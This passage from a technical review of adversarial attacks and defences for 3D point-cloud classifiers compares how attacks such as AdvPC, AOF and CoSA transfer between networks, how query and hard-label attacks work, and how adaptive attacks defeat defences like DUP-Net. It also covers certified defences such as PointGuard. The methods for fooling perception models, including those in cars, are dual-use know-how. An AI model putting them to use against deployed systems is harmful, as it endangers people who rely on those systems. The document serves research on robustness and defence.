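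These rates depend on knowing that each cloud really is a chair. An attack that starts from a real chair takes its label from the dataset, and the altered cloud stays close to the original, so it is reasonable to assume that the label still applies. AdvGCGAN does not start from a real object, so Dai and colleagues treat the requested label as the true one, with the auxiliary classifier as support. They argue that two different networks must have different class boundaries, and that adversarial clouds can be found between those boundaries. But the only certainty about such a cloud is that the two networks classify it differently. If it looks more like a table than a chair, the target network may be right and the auxiliary classifier wrong.

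The results against PointNet++ strengthen this doubt. PointNet++ misclassified about 99.9% of the generated clouds even before the second training stage, when nothing had yet rewarded the generator for fooling it. Dai and colleagues suggest that the clouds differ from real ones in local detail, to which PointNet++ is sensitive. If so, the network fails because the clouds are unlike anything in its training data, and a high success rate is a poor measure of how well the attack works.

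The quality measures also give mixed results. One is coverage, the share of real objects that are the closest match to at least one generated cloud. For chairs, coverage was 15% both after the first stage and after training against DGCNN, but only 3% after training against PointNet. Coverage describes the whole collection of clouds, so even a high value would not establish any single cloud's label.

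Asking people would show whether an adversarial example still belongs to its intended class. Song and colleagues had five online workers label each generated image, with the option of saying it belonged to no class, and took the majority answer. This procedure gave the correct label for 99.6% of real handwritten digits. The researchers then generated 1,000 images per digit against each of two networks hardened against attack, and the networks labeled every image as something other than the requested digit. People agreed with the requested label for 86.6% and 88.8% of the images, but for only 48.3% and 57.3% of the 1s. Without the human check, all of these images would have counted as successes, including the roughly half of the supposed 1s that people did not label as 1.

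*AT-GAN* (2019), a paper on generated images, also argues that the method of Song and colleagues needs human evaluation, because agreement from the auxiliary classifier cannot ensure that an image looks realistic to people. Dai and colleagues use the auxiliary classifier without a comparable labelling study, so their success rates are best read as rates of disagreement with the requested label.

Later methods keep some or all of a real object's points. Dai and Xiao (2024), in *Transferable 3D Adversarial Shape Completion using Diffusion Models*, fix 200 real points and fill in the rest of a 2,048-point cloud with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a shape step by step. The real points link the result to a known class, but they make up only about a tenth of it, and the completed cloud can have a completely different shape from the original. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds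 Using Diffusion Model* (2025) keeps the whole original and uses a diffusion model only to generate the added points, so there is much less doubt that the original label still applies.

### Moving, adding and deleting compared

The distance from the altered cloud to the original suits added points, while deleted points require the distance from the original to the altered cloud. For deletions, the Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any deleted point to its nearest remaining point, so it is small when the deletions are scattered and large when a chair leg is missing. A change in the number of points is easy to spot in a dataset where every cloud has 1,024, but much harder to spot in lidar data, where the number varies from scan to scan.

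| | Moving points | Adding points | Deleting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's freedom | Three coordinates for every existing point | Any number of new points, anywhere in space | Which existing points to leave out |
| Effect on PointNet's pooled values, without alignment | Up or down | Up only | Down only |
| Suitable measure | L2 norm, with a measure of the surface | Distance from altered cloud to original, and number of points added | Distance from original to altered cloud, and number of points deleted |
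| Visible trace | Spikes, rough or bent surfaces | Stray points or separate clumps | Gaps or missing parts |
| Nearest physical counterpart | An object with a changed shape | An attached or hovering object, or false laser returns | Something blocking the view, or a laser that suppresses real returns |

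## Attacking a model without access to it

The attacks with success rates near 100%, including *Topo-ADV*, need the target network's gradients. An attacker who has only the finished product must either query the network and adjust the altered clouds based on its outputs, or attack a substitute network (a surrogate) and rely on the attack transferring to the target.

For a query attack, researchers measure the success rate and the number of queries used. For a transfer attack, they make adversarial clouds on one trained network and feed the same files to another. The attacker gets no feedback and has one try per cloud.

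### Early attacks barely transferred

In 2018, Xiang and colleagues tested four other networks on the point clouds that had fooled their PointNet. The clouds rarely produced the chosen target class, so the researchers counted any wrong label as a success in their table.

| Attack on PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet, augmented training | PointNet, new starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
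| Moved points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Added points, Hausdorff penalty | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Added points, Chamfer penalty | 3.6% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Three clusters | 8.9% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Three airplanes | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 39.2% |

The network in the last column has the same design as the victim and differs only in its random starting weights, yet the attack that moves points fooled it just 5.5% of the time. That attack had overfitted to one training run. Clusters fooled the retrained PointNets much more often, probably because they start from critical points of the target class, which other PointNets also respond to. Clusters also change the cloud much more.

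Another possible reason for the poor transfer is that the 2018 loss stops falling once the cloud crosses the class boundary. *AdvPC* (Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues, 2019) removed this possible cause by setting the attack's target margin between the logits to 30. The resulting clouds, made on PointNet, still fooled one version of PointNet++ only 8.4% of the time, about the same as that network's 8.5% error rate on unaltered objects.

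Counting objects that the target misclassified even before the attack makes weak attacks look better than they are. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting 3D Adversarial Attacks with Attacking On Frequency*, therefore counted only objects that the target had classified correctly. For attacks transferred from PointNet to PointNet++, this lowered the 2018 attack's success rate from 12.8% to 5.0%, but their own method's only from 60.7% to 57.2%.

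### Making an attack less specific to one network

AdvPC, the attack by Hamdi and colleagues, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a cloud into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder has learned what ordinary objects look like, rebuilding removes most adversarial noise. AdvPC looks for a change that survives this cleaning, by minimising

0.75 × loss on the altered cloud + 0.25 × loss on the rebuilt cloud

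When built on PointNet and tested on DGCNN, the attack succeeded 22.4% of the time, up from 6.8% for the 2018 attack, although both figures include errors DGCNN would make without an attack. The rebuilt clouds often resemble a neighbouring class. In one example, a toilet becomes a chair, which is less alarming than the success rate alone suggests.

The 2022 method, AOF, alters an object's broad shape and leaves fine detail alone. It links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes a set of patterns over this graph (the eigenvectors of its Laplacian matrix), ordered from smooth, where neighbouring points move together, to rough, where they move apart. For two linked points with offsets of 0.06 and 0.02, the smooth part is 0.04 for both and the rough part is +0.02 and −0.02. AOF adjusts only the smoothest 100 of 1,024 patterns. The reasoning is that all classifiers depend on broad shape,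 and Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that PointNet still classified 96.5% of its training objects correctly from those 100 patterns alone. Under their stricter count, AOF transferred from PointNet to DGCNN 29.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% for AdvPC. Transfer into PointNet succeeded at most 14.0% of the time from any surrogate.

ITA, from *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, trains a small transformation model to find the distortion most likely to undo the attack, and optimizes the attack to work despite that distortion. Attacks built on PointNet then fooled DGCNN 42.2% of the time, up from 4.4%. Random rotations, shifts and jitter in place of the learned distortion gave at most 26.8%. Most of the benefit comes from the learned distortion and little from ITA's way of moving points, since adding the distortion to even the one-step FGSM raised its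 success rate from 0.6% to 34.5%.

PF-Attack, from 2023, randomly splits the perturbation into several smaller ones. An attack that still works in pieces presumably can't depend on one exact combination of offsets. PF-Attack's reported success rates vary a lot between papers. For attacks transferred from PointNet to DGCNN, with the same limit on how far points can move, the paper that introduced CoSA reports 24.8%, while *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) reports 10.4% and 19.1% in its two sets of tests.

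### CoSA

CoSA, short for Compact Subspace Attack, dates from January 2026 and has the highest transfer rates in most of its own comparisons. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* starts from the idea that a change described in terms of an object's class should mean the same thing to every classifier. The attack works as follows:

1. An autoencoder, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns each cloud into a code z of 384 numbers.
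2. For each class, the program sorts the codes of known objects into five groups. The average code of each group is a prototype, roughly a typical version of a chair or a car. The five prototypes form the columns of a matrix D.
3. The program approximates the victim object's code as a mixture of its class's prototypes, Dα. It chooses the weights α to keep the error small and to use few prototypes, and leaves them fixed from then on.
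4. The attack alters the prototypes instead of the points. The new code is z′ = (D + UΓ)α, where U holds three directions in the space of codes and Γ sets how far each prototype moves along them.
5. The decoder turns z′ back into a cloud, and the surrogate classifies it. The program adjusts U and Γ to cause an error while keeping the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances small. It does this 2,000 times.
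6. It clips the final cloud so that no coordinate differs from the original by more than the budget.

The table shows how often adversarial point clouds made to fool PointNet also fooled three other networks. Each cell gives the rate at a perturbation budget of 0.18, then at 0.45. KNN is the attack by Tsai and colleagues. ShapeAdv perturbs an autoencoder's latent code without using prototypes, and MAT-Adv works on an object's skeleton. CFG, from *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025), concentrates on features that matter across models.

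| Attack | ModelNet40: DGCNN | ModelNet40: PCT | ModelNet40: PointMamba | ScanObjectNN: DGCNN | ScanObjectNN: PCT | ScanObjectNN: PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.4 / 1.5 | 4.9 / 5.2 | 1.3 / 1.0 | 9.0 / 9.0 | 6.0 / 5.5 | 1.2 / 1.6 |
| KNN | 6.0 / 6.4 | 6.9 / 6.9 | 5.6 / 5.7 | 49.3 / 49.8 | 54.4 / 54.0 | 45.2 / 45.1 |
| AdvPC | 22.4 / 22.6 | 16.3 / 16.2 | 29.0 / 28.9 | 36.4 / 36.4 | 49.8 / 48.3 | 35.2 / 35.2 |
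| AOF | 29.4 / 30.9 | 25.7 / 26.9 | 36.5 / 36.7 | 44.8 / 44.4 | 53.3 / 52.3 | 43.4 / 43.6 |
| PF-Attack | 24.8 / 28.8 | 23.4 / 28.7 | 38.2 / 48.5 | 40.3 / 40.8 | 45.6 / 47.1 | 47.1 / 48.5 |
| ShapeAdv | 23.5 / 26.2 | 21.7 / 22.1 | 19.1 / 19.3 | 20.4 / 23.1 | 21.3 / 24.6 | 16.2 / 18.4 |
| MAT-Adv | 30.2 / 36.8 | 28.7 / 35.3 | 35.2 / 37.8 | 44.9 / 46.9 | 54.2 / 50.1 | 42.3 / 43.1 |
| CFG | 39.3 / 49.3 | 30.4 / 48.6 | 50.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 54.3 | 62.8 / 63.8 | 52.8 / 56.1 |
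| CoSA | 55.1 / 58.1 | 48.8 / 54.2 | 62.7 / 65.6 | 66.2 / 69.2 | 73.6 / 75.7 | 63.6 / 67.2 |

An attack's success depends on the surrogate as well as the method. On ModelNet40 with a budget of 0.18, CoSA averages 51% over the twelve pairs of different networks. Its highest and lowest results come from the same two networks, with 74.3% from PCT to PointMamba and 33.2% from PointMamba to PCT.

The ScanObjectNN results need careful interpretation. KNN was not designed to transfer, yet it fools DGCNN on this dataset 49.3% of the time, more often than AdvPC, AOF and PF-Attack. Networks trained on noisy scans may simply be easy to fool. Testing them with random noise of the same size would be a good control for this.

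The reason CoSA works is also less clear than its name suggests. For a single object, the weights α are fixed, so the whole change to the code is one vector, UΓα. If the attack fits U afresh for each object, that vector can point anywhere in the space of codes, and the limit of three directions rules nothing out. The paper's ablation fits this reading. With a budget of 0.18, transfer from PointNet to DGCNN was 27.4% with neither restriction, 32.2% with the three directions alone, 52.3% with the prototypes alone and 55.1% with both.

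So most of the gain comes from the prototypes. But five typical chairs can't reproduce every chair, which makes the decoded cloud an approximation even before the attack changes anything. The error rate on these unaltered approximations would show how much of the 55% is due to the attack.

### What a budget of 0.18 or 0.45 allows

These budgets are L-infinity limits. On the 4.5-metre car, a budget of 0.18 lets each point move about 40 centimetres along each axis, or 70 centimetres diagonally. A budget of 0.45 allows about a metre along each axis, so if the car is 1.8 metres wide, a point on the door could end up beyond the middle of the car.

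Hamdi and colleagues chose 0.18 because their attack on DGCNN reached its maximum success there, and they describe 0.45 as an arbitrary value about halfway through the rest of their range. Neither number was based on what people can see. Later papers kept both so that their results would be comparable.

Most points probably stay well inside the limit. AOF's transfer rate grows quickly at small budgets and slowly afterwards, and in the table, a budget two and a half times as large raises the transfer rate from PointNet to DGCNN by 1.5 percentage points. The distance the points actually moved is a better guide. For CoSA on PointNet, the average Chamfer distance is 0.00175 and the Hausdorff distance is 0.0107. If these are squared distances, a typical point lies about 9 centimetres from the original car and the farthest about 23. If not, the figures are 4 millimetres and 2.4 centimetres. The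 squared reading seems more likely, because a cloud rebuilt from five prototypes is unlikely to match the original to within 2.4 centimetres everywhere.

On that reading, a viewer would easily notice the change beside the original, but perhaps not without it. CoSA's example pictures show coherent shapes without stray points, and a smoothly deformed car still looks like a car. But CoSA's Chamfer distance is 43 times that of the 2018 attack in the same comparison, so better transfer came with a much larger change.

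An attack may not need to change the point cloud much. ITA moves points by at most 0.02, about 4.5 centimetres on the car, and only perpendicular to the surface. Its attacks made on PointNet fool DGCNN 42.2% of the time, a higher rate than any method in the CoSA table except CFG at the larger budget and CoSA itself. ITA's rate isn't strictly comparable with the others, because the CoSA comparison leaves ITA out and ITA's tests used only 250 objects from ten classes. Rerunning CoSA with a limit of 0.02 would be more informative than repeating it at 0.45.

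### A diffusion model as the attacker

*Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) describes an attack that needs no surrogate classifier. The attack encodes objects from other classes and uses those codes to steer a diffusion model, so that a bottle, for instance, gains points that suggest a different object. The paper's headline success rate is about 90%, but its main black-box comparison gives 86% on PointNet++, 87% on CurveNet and 86% on PointConv, a network that applies convolution to points. On three classes of ShapeNet, the rates range from 64% to 93%.

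The paper is unclear about how much access the attack assumes. The threat model limits the attacker's access to both the target's parameters and its outputs, but the method section also mentions a "query update module" and query attacks. The printed loss contains only distances from the original cloud, so it doesn't show how the attack uses the target's outputs, if they are used at all.

The number of points is also unclear. The experimental settings don't include a count of added points, and one of the distance terms pairs every original point with a counterpart in the new cloud, which makes sense only if the number of points stays the same. The distances are large. By the paper's squared formulas, the typical gap is about 0.13 and the largest is 0.27 in a unit cube. If the cube's sides are 1 long, these gaps are roughly 60 centimetres and 1.2 metres on the car.

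The baselines also suggest that the test was very permissive. With a limit of 0.32, FGSM transferred from PointNet to PointNet++ 68.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% in the ITA paper. When the simplest gradient attack transfers that well, the clouds have probably lost much of their shape, so a wrong label is weak evidence about the classifier. The success rate also includes objects that the network would have misclassified without the attack. The paper acknowledges that the method is slow and deforms objects more than the better white-box attacks do. Its conclusion mentions attacking an autopilot system, but the experiments use only CAD models.

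### Querying the target

An attacker who can query the model and see its scores can estimate a gradient by shifting one coordinate at a time and measuring how the score changes. For 1,024 points, that takes 3,073 queries per step, or about 1.5 million for an attack of 500 steps. Liu, Zhang and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because they need too many queries.

A surrogate model can reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2022), which introduced SI-Adv, also describes a query attack that uses the surrogate's gradients to pick changes that are likely to matter, then checks their effect on the target's outputs. The attack worked almost as well when the surrogate was a simple PointNet, so a rough surrogate seems to be enough as long as the attack checks each change against the target.

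Many products return only a label. *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds* (2024) handles this case by searching for the boundary between two classes. If one cloud is labelled "car" and another "sofa", halving the gap between them ten times locates the boundary to within a thousandth of the original gap. Starting from a cloud on the boundary, the attack uses further labels to estimate a direction, then moves along the boundary to improve the perturbation. It can target a chosen class, which rarely works with transfer attacks.

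In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi and Dinesh (2022) used neither a surrogate nor queries. They fitted a linear regression to 14 features of the point cloud to predict which points a network depends on. The predictions were far better than chance on four networks and carried over to unseen networks. Some of the weakness therefore lies in the shapes themselves, so keeping the network secret does not hide it.

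### An unknown network in a car

CoSA's average of 51% suggests that keeping the network secret is weak protection, since an attacker who guesses the wrong one could still fool the target about half the time. But in these tests the surrogate and the target had learned the same classes from the same dataset. A car maker trains on its own recordings and labels, which the attacker would not have.

Ordinary training choices can weaken these attacks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues generated adversarial point clouds on a DGCNN and tested them on networks trained with random rotations, scaling, jitter and missing points. The AOF attack lost between 16% and 64% of its success, depending on the network. The largest loss was on another DGCNN, so matching the architecture evidently didn't help much.

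The attacker's goal matters even more, because all the high transfer rates are for untargeted attacks. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues aimed at a chosen class, four methods transferred from DGCNN between 0.2% and 4.1% of the time. Someone who wants a truck to pass for one particular harmless object would therefore nearly always fail. An untargeted attack may only make the car mistake the truck for a bus, which it would still need to brake for.

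A rate of 51% is the share of objects for which the attack works, not the chance that each attempt will succeed, because a cloud that fails to fool a network once will usually fail again on the same network. An attacker could buy the same kind of car and test several versions in private, which amounts to a slow query attack. The attacker would still need a way to present the altered points to the car's sensor, because an outsider can't give the car a coordinate file. Some attacks on the lidar sensor require no knowledge of the model.

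## Defences and how well they hold

A defence can clean up the point cloud before the classifier receives it, or it can change the classifier. Naderi and Bajić call these data-focused and model-focused defences. Certified methods do some of both. They classify many random parts of a cloud, take a vote, and calculate how many points an attacker would have to change to overturn the result. A car may also have protection outside the classifier, such as lidar hardware that rejects false pulses or a cross-check against other sensors.

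Researchers report a defence's accuracy on unaltered point clouds (its clean accuracy) and on attacked ones. Accuracy on attacked clouds depends heavily on how researchers make them. Often they attack the classifier without its defence, then test the defence on the resulting clouds. An adaptive attack instead targets the classifier and the defence together, and in one case it reduced accuracy from 84.5% to 0%.

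### Filtering out stray points

Statistical outlier removal measures how isolated each point is. For a point p, let d(p) be the average distance to its k nearest neighbours, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of d over the whole cloud. The filter keeps p only if

d(p) < μ + α × σ

Statistical outlier removal deletes any point whose average distance to its k nearest neighbours is more than α standard deviations above the mean for the cloud. Common settings are k = 2 and α = 1.1. If the distances average 0.040 with a standard deviation of 0.010, the cut-off is 0.051. The filter then removes a lone point that sticks out from the surface but keeps one that has slid 0.005 along it. If the distances followed a normal curve, the filter would also remove about 14% of the points in an unaltered cloud, or 139 of 1,024. Classifiers lose little accuracy as a result. In tests by Jung and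 colleagues on ModelNet40, the filter lowered accuracy on unaltered clouds from 87.6% to 86.3% for PointNet and from 90.1% to 87.5% for DGCNN.

The filter fails when an attack leaves no stray points. On PointNet, it restored accuracy to 85.4% against the 2018 attack that moves points, but only to 16.7% against HiT-Adv, which bends the surface smoothly. With k = 2, the filter may also keep a tight group of three points, however far the group is from the object.

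Even deleting points at random helps against some attacks. It raised PointNet's accuracy against the 2018 attack from 0% to 79.7%. Random deletion cannot identify adversarial points, so this result mostly shows how easily clouds just across the class boundary can be returned to the correct class.

DUP-Net, from 2019, follows the outlier filter with PU-Net, a network that produces a denser cloud from the surviving points, which should fill gaps and smooth the surface. Across eleven attacks on PointNet, Jung and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 72.3% with DUP-Net and 65.8% with the filter alone. On DGCNN, the upsampling reduced the average from 69.6% to 42.2%. DUP-Net also cut DGCNN's accuracy on clean clouds to 54.2%, so the attacks are not the main cause of the drop. DGCNN relies on links between neighbouring points, so it is probably sensitive to the new spacing.

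### Restoring the original shape

IF-Defense uses a neural network to estimate the object's surface from the cloud, then adjusts the points' coordinates in many small steps until they fit that surface. On ModelNet40, PointNet averaged 80.6% accuracy and DGCNN 81.4% with this defence under the same eleven attacks. But on real scans from ScanObjectNN, it reduced PointNet's clean accuracy from 80.4% to 43.3%, presumably because the surface network is suited to complete objects and distorts scans with missing parts. IF-Defense also takes 3.2 seconds per cloud, which is too slow for a moving car.

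Diffusion purification adds random noise to every coordinate to mask the attacker's offsets. A diffusion model trained on ordinary objects then removes the noise step by step. Too little noise leaves the attack intact, while too much erases the details that distinguish classes. Ada3Diff, a 2023 method, therefore estimates how distorted each cloud is and chooses the amount of noise to match. *PWAVEP* tested a reimplementation of Ada3Diff on DGCNN, because the original code was not available. Accuracy ranged from 65.1% against HiT-Adv to 86.8% against Eidos.

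PWAVEP's own method, from February 2026, needs no training. It splits the cloud's coordinates into smooth and rough patterns, much as the AOF attack does, but confines each pattern to a small neighbourhood:

1. The program links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and computes the local patterns, called graph wavelets.
2. It measures how strongly each of the finer patterns affects the classifier's loss. The true label is unknown, so it uses the classifier's own answer instead.
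3. It adds a score for unusual spacing and ranks the points by the total.
4. For the points ranked just below the top 1%, down to the top 10%, it sets the most influential fine pattern to zero and rebuilds the cloud.
5. It deletes the top 1%.

In a cloud of 1,024 points, the method smooths about 92 points and deletes about 10. It lowers clean accuracy by only about one percentage point, but it needs the classifier's gradients for every cloud. Estimating them from the classifier's outputs instead lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on average and by up to 19 on PointNet++.

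The method assumes that attackers prefer rough changes. *PWAVEP* supports this with a calculation based on the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that turns one cloud into the other. For the same perturbation energy, a rough change produces a smaller distance than a smooth one. But attackers can ignore that distance. AOF, which changes only the smoothest patterns, is not among the five main attacks in *PWAVEP*. HiT-Adv also makes smooth changes, and the method's ModelNet40 accuracy was lowest against it on three of four networks, including 66.5% on PointNet. A simple filter that removes all rough patterns did almost as well on DGCNN, averaging 76.5% over the five attacks, compared with 79.1% for the full method.

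APC, published by Jung and colleagues in April 2026, trains a small network to undo attacks. The network computes a counter-offset for each point from its position, its neighbours and the overall shape. Adding these counter-offsets to the attacked cloud should restore something close to the original. The network is trained on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, with a loss that penalises the Chamfer distance from the clean cloud, differences in the classifier's features, and wrong labels. It takes 0.002 seconds per cloud but, like several other methods, relies on an outlier filter being applied first.

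Learning from examples creates a risk of overfitting to them. When Jung and colleagues trained APC on PointNet with only one type of attack, accuracy averaged 86.2% against that attack and 74.8% against the others. The final version therefore trains on three: KNN, HiT-Adv and point deletion. All three are also among the eleven test attacks, which affects the comparison with IF-Defense:

| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | APC | IF-Defense |
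|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 87.4% | 86.9% |
| Average, three attacks used to train APC | 80.0% | 74.4% |
| Average, eight other attacks | 84.7% | 84.0% |

Most of APC's accuracy advantage on DGCNN comes from the attacks in its training set. Its advantage is much larger on ScanObjectNN, where it averages 81.9% accuracy over seven attacks, compared with 50.6% for IF-Defense. It is also 1,600 times faster than IF-Defense.

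### Changing how the classifier learns

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns. For each batch of training clouds, an inner attack looks for the most damaging allowed offsets δ, and the training program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on those altered clouds:

minimise over the weights: average of ( max over allowed δ of loss(X + δ) )

The method is expensive because every training step includes an attack, and the network may learn to resist only that kind of attack.

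PointCutMix trains the classifier on point clouds made by replacing some of the points in one cloud with points from another. This discourages the network from relying on any single part of an object and requires no adversarial examples.

In *3D-ANC* (November 2025), Huang, Li and colleagues proposed keeping the classes further apart inside the network. A classifier's last layer has one direction for each class, and the classifier predicts the class whose direction best matches the object's features. Ordinary training can leave some of these directions close together, so a small change to an object may change its predicted class. 3D-ANC spaces the directions as far apart as possible. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two directions is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 91.5 degrees for 40.

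The whole arrangement can rotate during training, but the angles stay fixed. An extra loss pulls each object's features towards the average of its class and pushes them away from the nearest other class. Clean accuracy rose from 88.9% to 90.9% for DGCNN on ModelNet40 but fell from 78.6% to 74.1% for PointNet on ShapeNet.

Huang and colleagues tested nine untargeted attacks. The table shows DGCNN's accuracy on ModelNet40 against SI-Adv (which slides points along the surface), its average accuracy against five older attacks, and its lowest accuracy against any of the nine.

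| Defence | SI-Adv | Average of five older attacks | Lowest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 27.2% | 0.0% |
| Outlier removal | 6.2% | 31.4% | 6.2% |
| Diffusion | 13.5% | 46.9% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | 28.6% | 2.5% |
| PointCutMix | 41.9% | 41.4% | 19.5% |
| 3D-ANC | 28.4% | 80.9% | 28.4% |

An attacker can choose the attack, so a defence's lowest result matters more than an average, though the paper emphasises the 80.9%. 3D-ANC's lowest result is still the highest in the table, but at that level it labels fewer than three in ten objects correctly. Accuracy would fall further if the attacker could choose the best attack for each object.

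Two details weaken the comparison. 3D-ANC includes an outlier filter in front of the network, while the paper describes no such filter for adversarial training or PointCutMix. The diffusion result may also be wrong. The paper gives 13.5% for diffusion against SI-Adv on both DGCNN and PCT, and three other results for DUP-Net and diffusion are also identical for the two networks. This is unlikely to be chance, so somebody may have copied figures from one table to the other.

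### One attack, three results

Huang and colleagues, *PWAVEP*, and Jung and colleagues all tested SI-Adv against DGCNN on ModelNet40 with outlier removal as a baseline, but their results differ greatly.

| Paper | No defence | Outlier removal | New method | Clean accuracy with new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2.5% | 6.2% | 28.4% (3D-ANC) | 90.9% |
| *PWAVEP* | 0.2% | 61.8% | 74.5% (PWAVEP) | about 1 point below undefended |
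| Jung and colleagues | 0.9% | 74.9% | 82.4% (APC) | 87.4% |

The same simple filter's accuracy ranges from 6.2% to 74.9%. APC's accuracy is almost three times that of 3D-ANC, but APC improves on the filter by only 7.5 percentage points, compared with 13 for PWAVEP and 22 for 3D-ANC. The attack's settings probably explain much of the variation in the filter's accuracy. Huang and colleagues strengthened the attacks by tuning them on a validation set, and used clouds of 2,048 points, twice as many as Jung and colleagues. A fair ranking would require testing every defence on the same attacked clouds or, preferably, with the same attack program targeting each complete defence.

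### Attacks that account for the defence

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) tested DUP-Net with an adaptive attack in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. DUP-Net's outlier filter seems to block gradient attacks because it either keeps a point or removes it. Their attack gets around this by treating the filter's decision as fixed within each step. At each step, it checks which points the filter would keep, computes gradients for those points through PU-Net and PointNet, and moves them.

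| Target of the attack | Accuracy of PointNet alone | Accuracy of PointNet with DUP-Net | Average L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3% | 86.3% | 0 |
| PointNet only | 0.0% | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| PU-Net and PointNet | 2.3% | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Filter, PU-Net and PointNet | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.62 |

The second row reproduces the test in the original DUP-Net paper, where the attack seemed to reduce the defence's accuracy by less than two percentage points. When the attack took account of the whole defence, it succeeded every time. DUP-Net did force the attacker to make a change about twice as large in L2 norm. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, a norm of 1.62 is about 0.05 per point, or 11 centimetres on a car 4.5 metres long. But a PGD attack that moved no coordinate by more than 0.01, about 2 centimetres on the car, still left DUP-Net with an accuracy of 5.4%.

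Sun and colleagues also broke GvG-PointNet++, a 2020 defence built into the network. It predicts the object's centre from each local region of the cloud and ignores regions whose prediction is far off. With an L2 budget of 0.08, an attack on the classification loss alone reduced accuracy to 25.2%. Accuracy fell to 7.5% when the attack also kept the centre predictions accurate, so that the network did not ignore the altered regions. Another version instead spoiled as many predictions as possible, so that the network discarded most of the object. This reduced accuracy to 0% when every coordinate could move by up to 0.05.

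None of the three newest papers reports a comparable test in its main experiments:

- Jung and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, but the attacks target the classifier and not APC. APC is itself a neural network, so an attacker could compute gradients straight through it and handle the outlier filter as Sun and colleagues did.
- *PWAVEP* gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the dataset, but reports no attack on the purification step. Its wavelet transform has gradients, and an attacker could hold the ranking of the points fixed for one step at a time.
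- Huang and colleagues report no attack designed around both the class directions and the outlier filter. An attack on 3D-ANC might, for example, push an object's features directly towards another class's direction while avoiding the filter.

How well adversarial training appears to work can depend heavily on which model the attack was made against. Jung and colleagues' adversarially trained PointNet scored 85.9% on clean clouds and 85.8% under PGD. A PointNet that Sun and colleagues trained in a similar way fell from 80.5% to 16.1% when they attacked it directly with 200 PGD steps. The two experiments used different budgets, but a loss of only 0.1 points would be remarkable for a true white-box attack. Jung and colleagues probably made the attacked clouds against the original, undefended PointNet, which would mean they tested whether the attack transfers to the defended model.

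Until someone tests the new defences with an adaptive attack, figures such as APC's 83.4% average on DGCNN measure protection only against attackers who are unaware of the defence. An adaptive attack might still fail or need visibly larger changes.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence provides a proof that, for a given cloud, changing at most r points cannot alter the predicted label, whatever method the attacker uses. *PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) introduced the first such defence to cover moved, added and deleted points. It classifies many small random samples of the cloud and takes the majority vote. If an attacker changes only a few points, most samples contain none of the changed points.

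To see how the proof works, suppose that PointGuard classifies every possible pair of points in a ten-point cloud. Of the 45 pairs, 40 get the label "car" and 5 get "sofa". To certify the result, PointGuard assumes that every pair the attacker can affect will be misclassified.

| Edit | Worst case | Votes: car to sofa | Label certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 2 points | 17 pairs switch from car to sofa | 23 to 22 | Yes |
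| Move 3 points | 24 pairs switch | 16 to 29 | No |
| Add 3 points | 33 new pairs vote sofa | 40 to 38 | Yes |
| Add 4 points | 46 new pairs vote sofa | 40 to 51 | No |
| Delete 4 points | 30 pairs that voted car disappear | 10 to 5 | Yes |
| Delete 5 points | 35 pairs that voted car disappear | 5 to 5 | No |

The certificate therefore covers two moved points, three added ones or four deleted ones. It holds even if the attacker moves the two points a kilometre away, because the proof uses only the number of affected pairs. For moved points, the general condition is

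1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k) < (p₁ − p₂)/2

Here n is the number of points, k is the size of each sample, and C(n, k) is the number of possible samples. The vote shares of the leading class and the runner-up are p₁ and p₂. With two moved points in the example, the left side is 1 − 28/45 = 0.378 and the right side is (40/45 − 5/45)/2 = 0.389, so the condition holds.

A real cloud has too many possible samples to classify them all. Liu, Jia and Gong used clouds of 2,048 points and classified 10,000 random samples of 16 points each. This only estimates the vote shares, so the researchers allowed for sampling error, with a 0.01% chance that the allowance was too small. *PointCert* (2023) calls this a probabilistic guarantee, whereas a deterministic one is always correct. The guarantee in the ten-point example is deterministic because every pair is counted.

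Researchers measure these defences by certified accuracy at r points, the share of test objects that are classified correctly and certified against at least r changes. With 30 modified points, PointGuard reached 69.7% on ModelNet40 using PointNet. About 21% of its samples would contain at least one of the 30 points, so the correct class must lead the vote by about 42 percentage points.

An older method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to every coordinate and takes a vote over many noisy copies. Its certified accuracy in the same comparison was 0%, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because smoothing certifies a limit on total L2 movement, not on the number of points changed. Liu, Jia and Gong converted one to the other by assuming that each point could cross the whole space. Under that assumption, smoothing would have needed an L2 limit of about 19 to cover 30 points. Smoothing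 is better suited to attacks that move every point slightly, which PointGuard's certificate does not cover.

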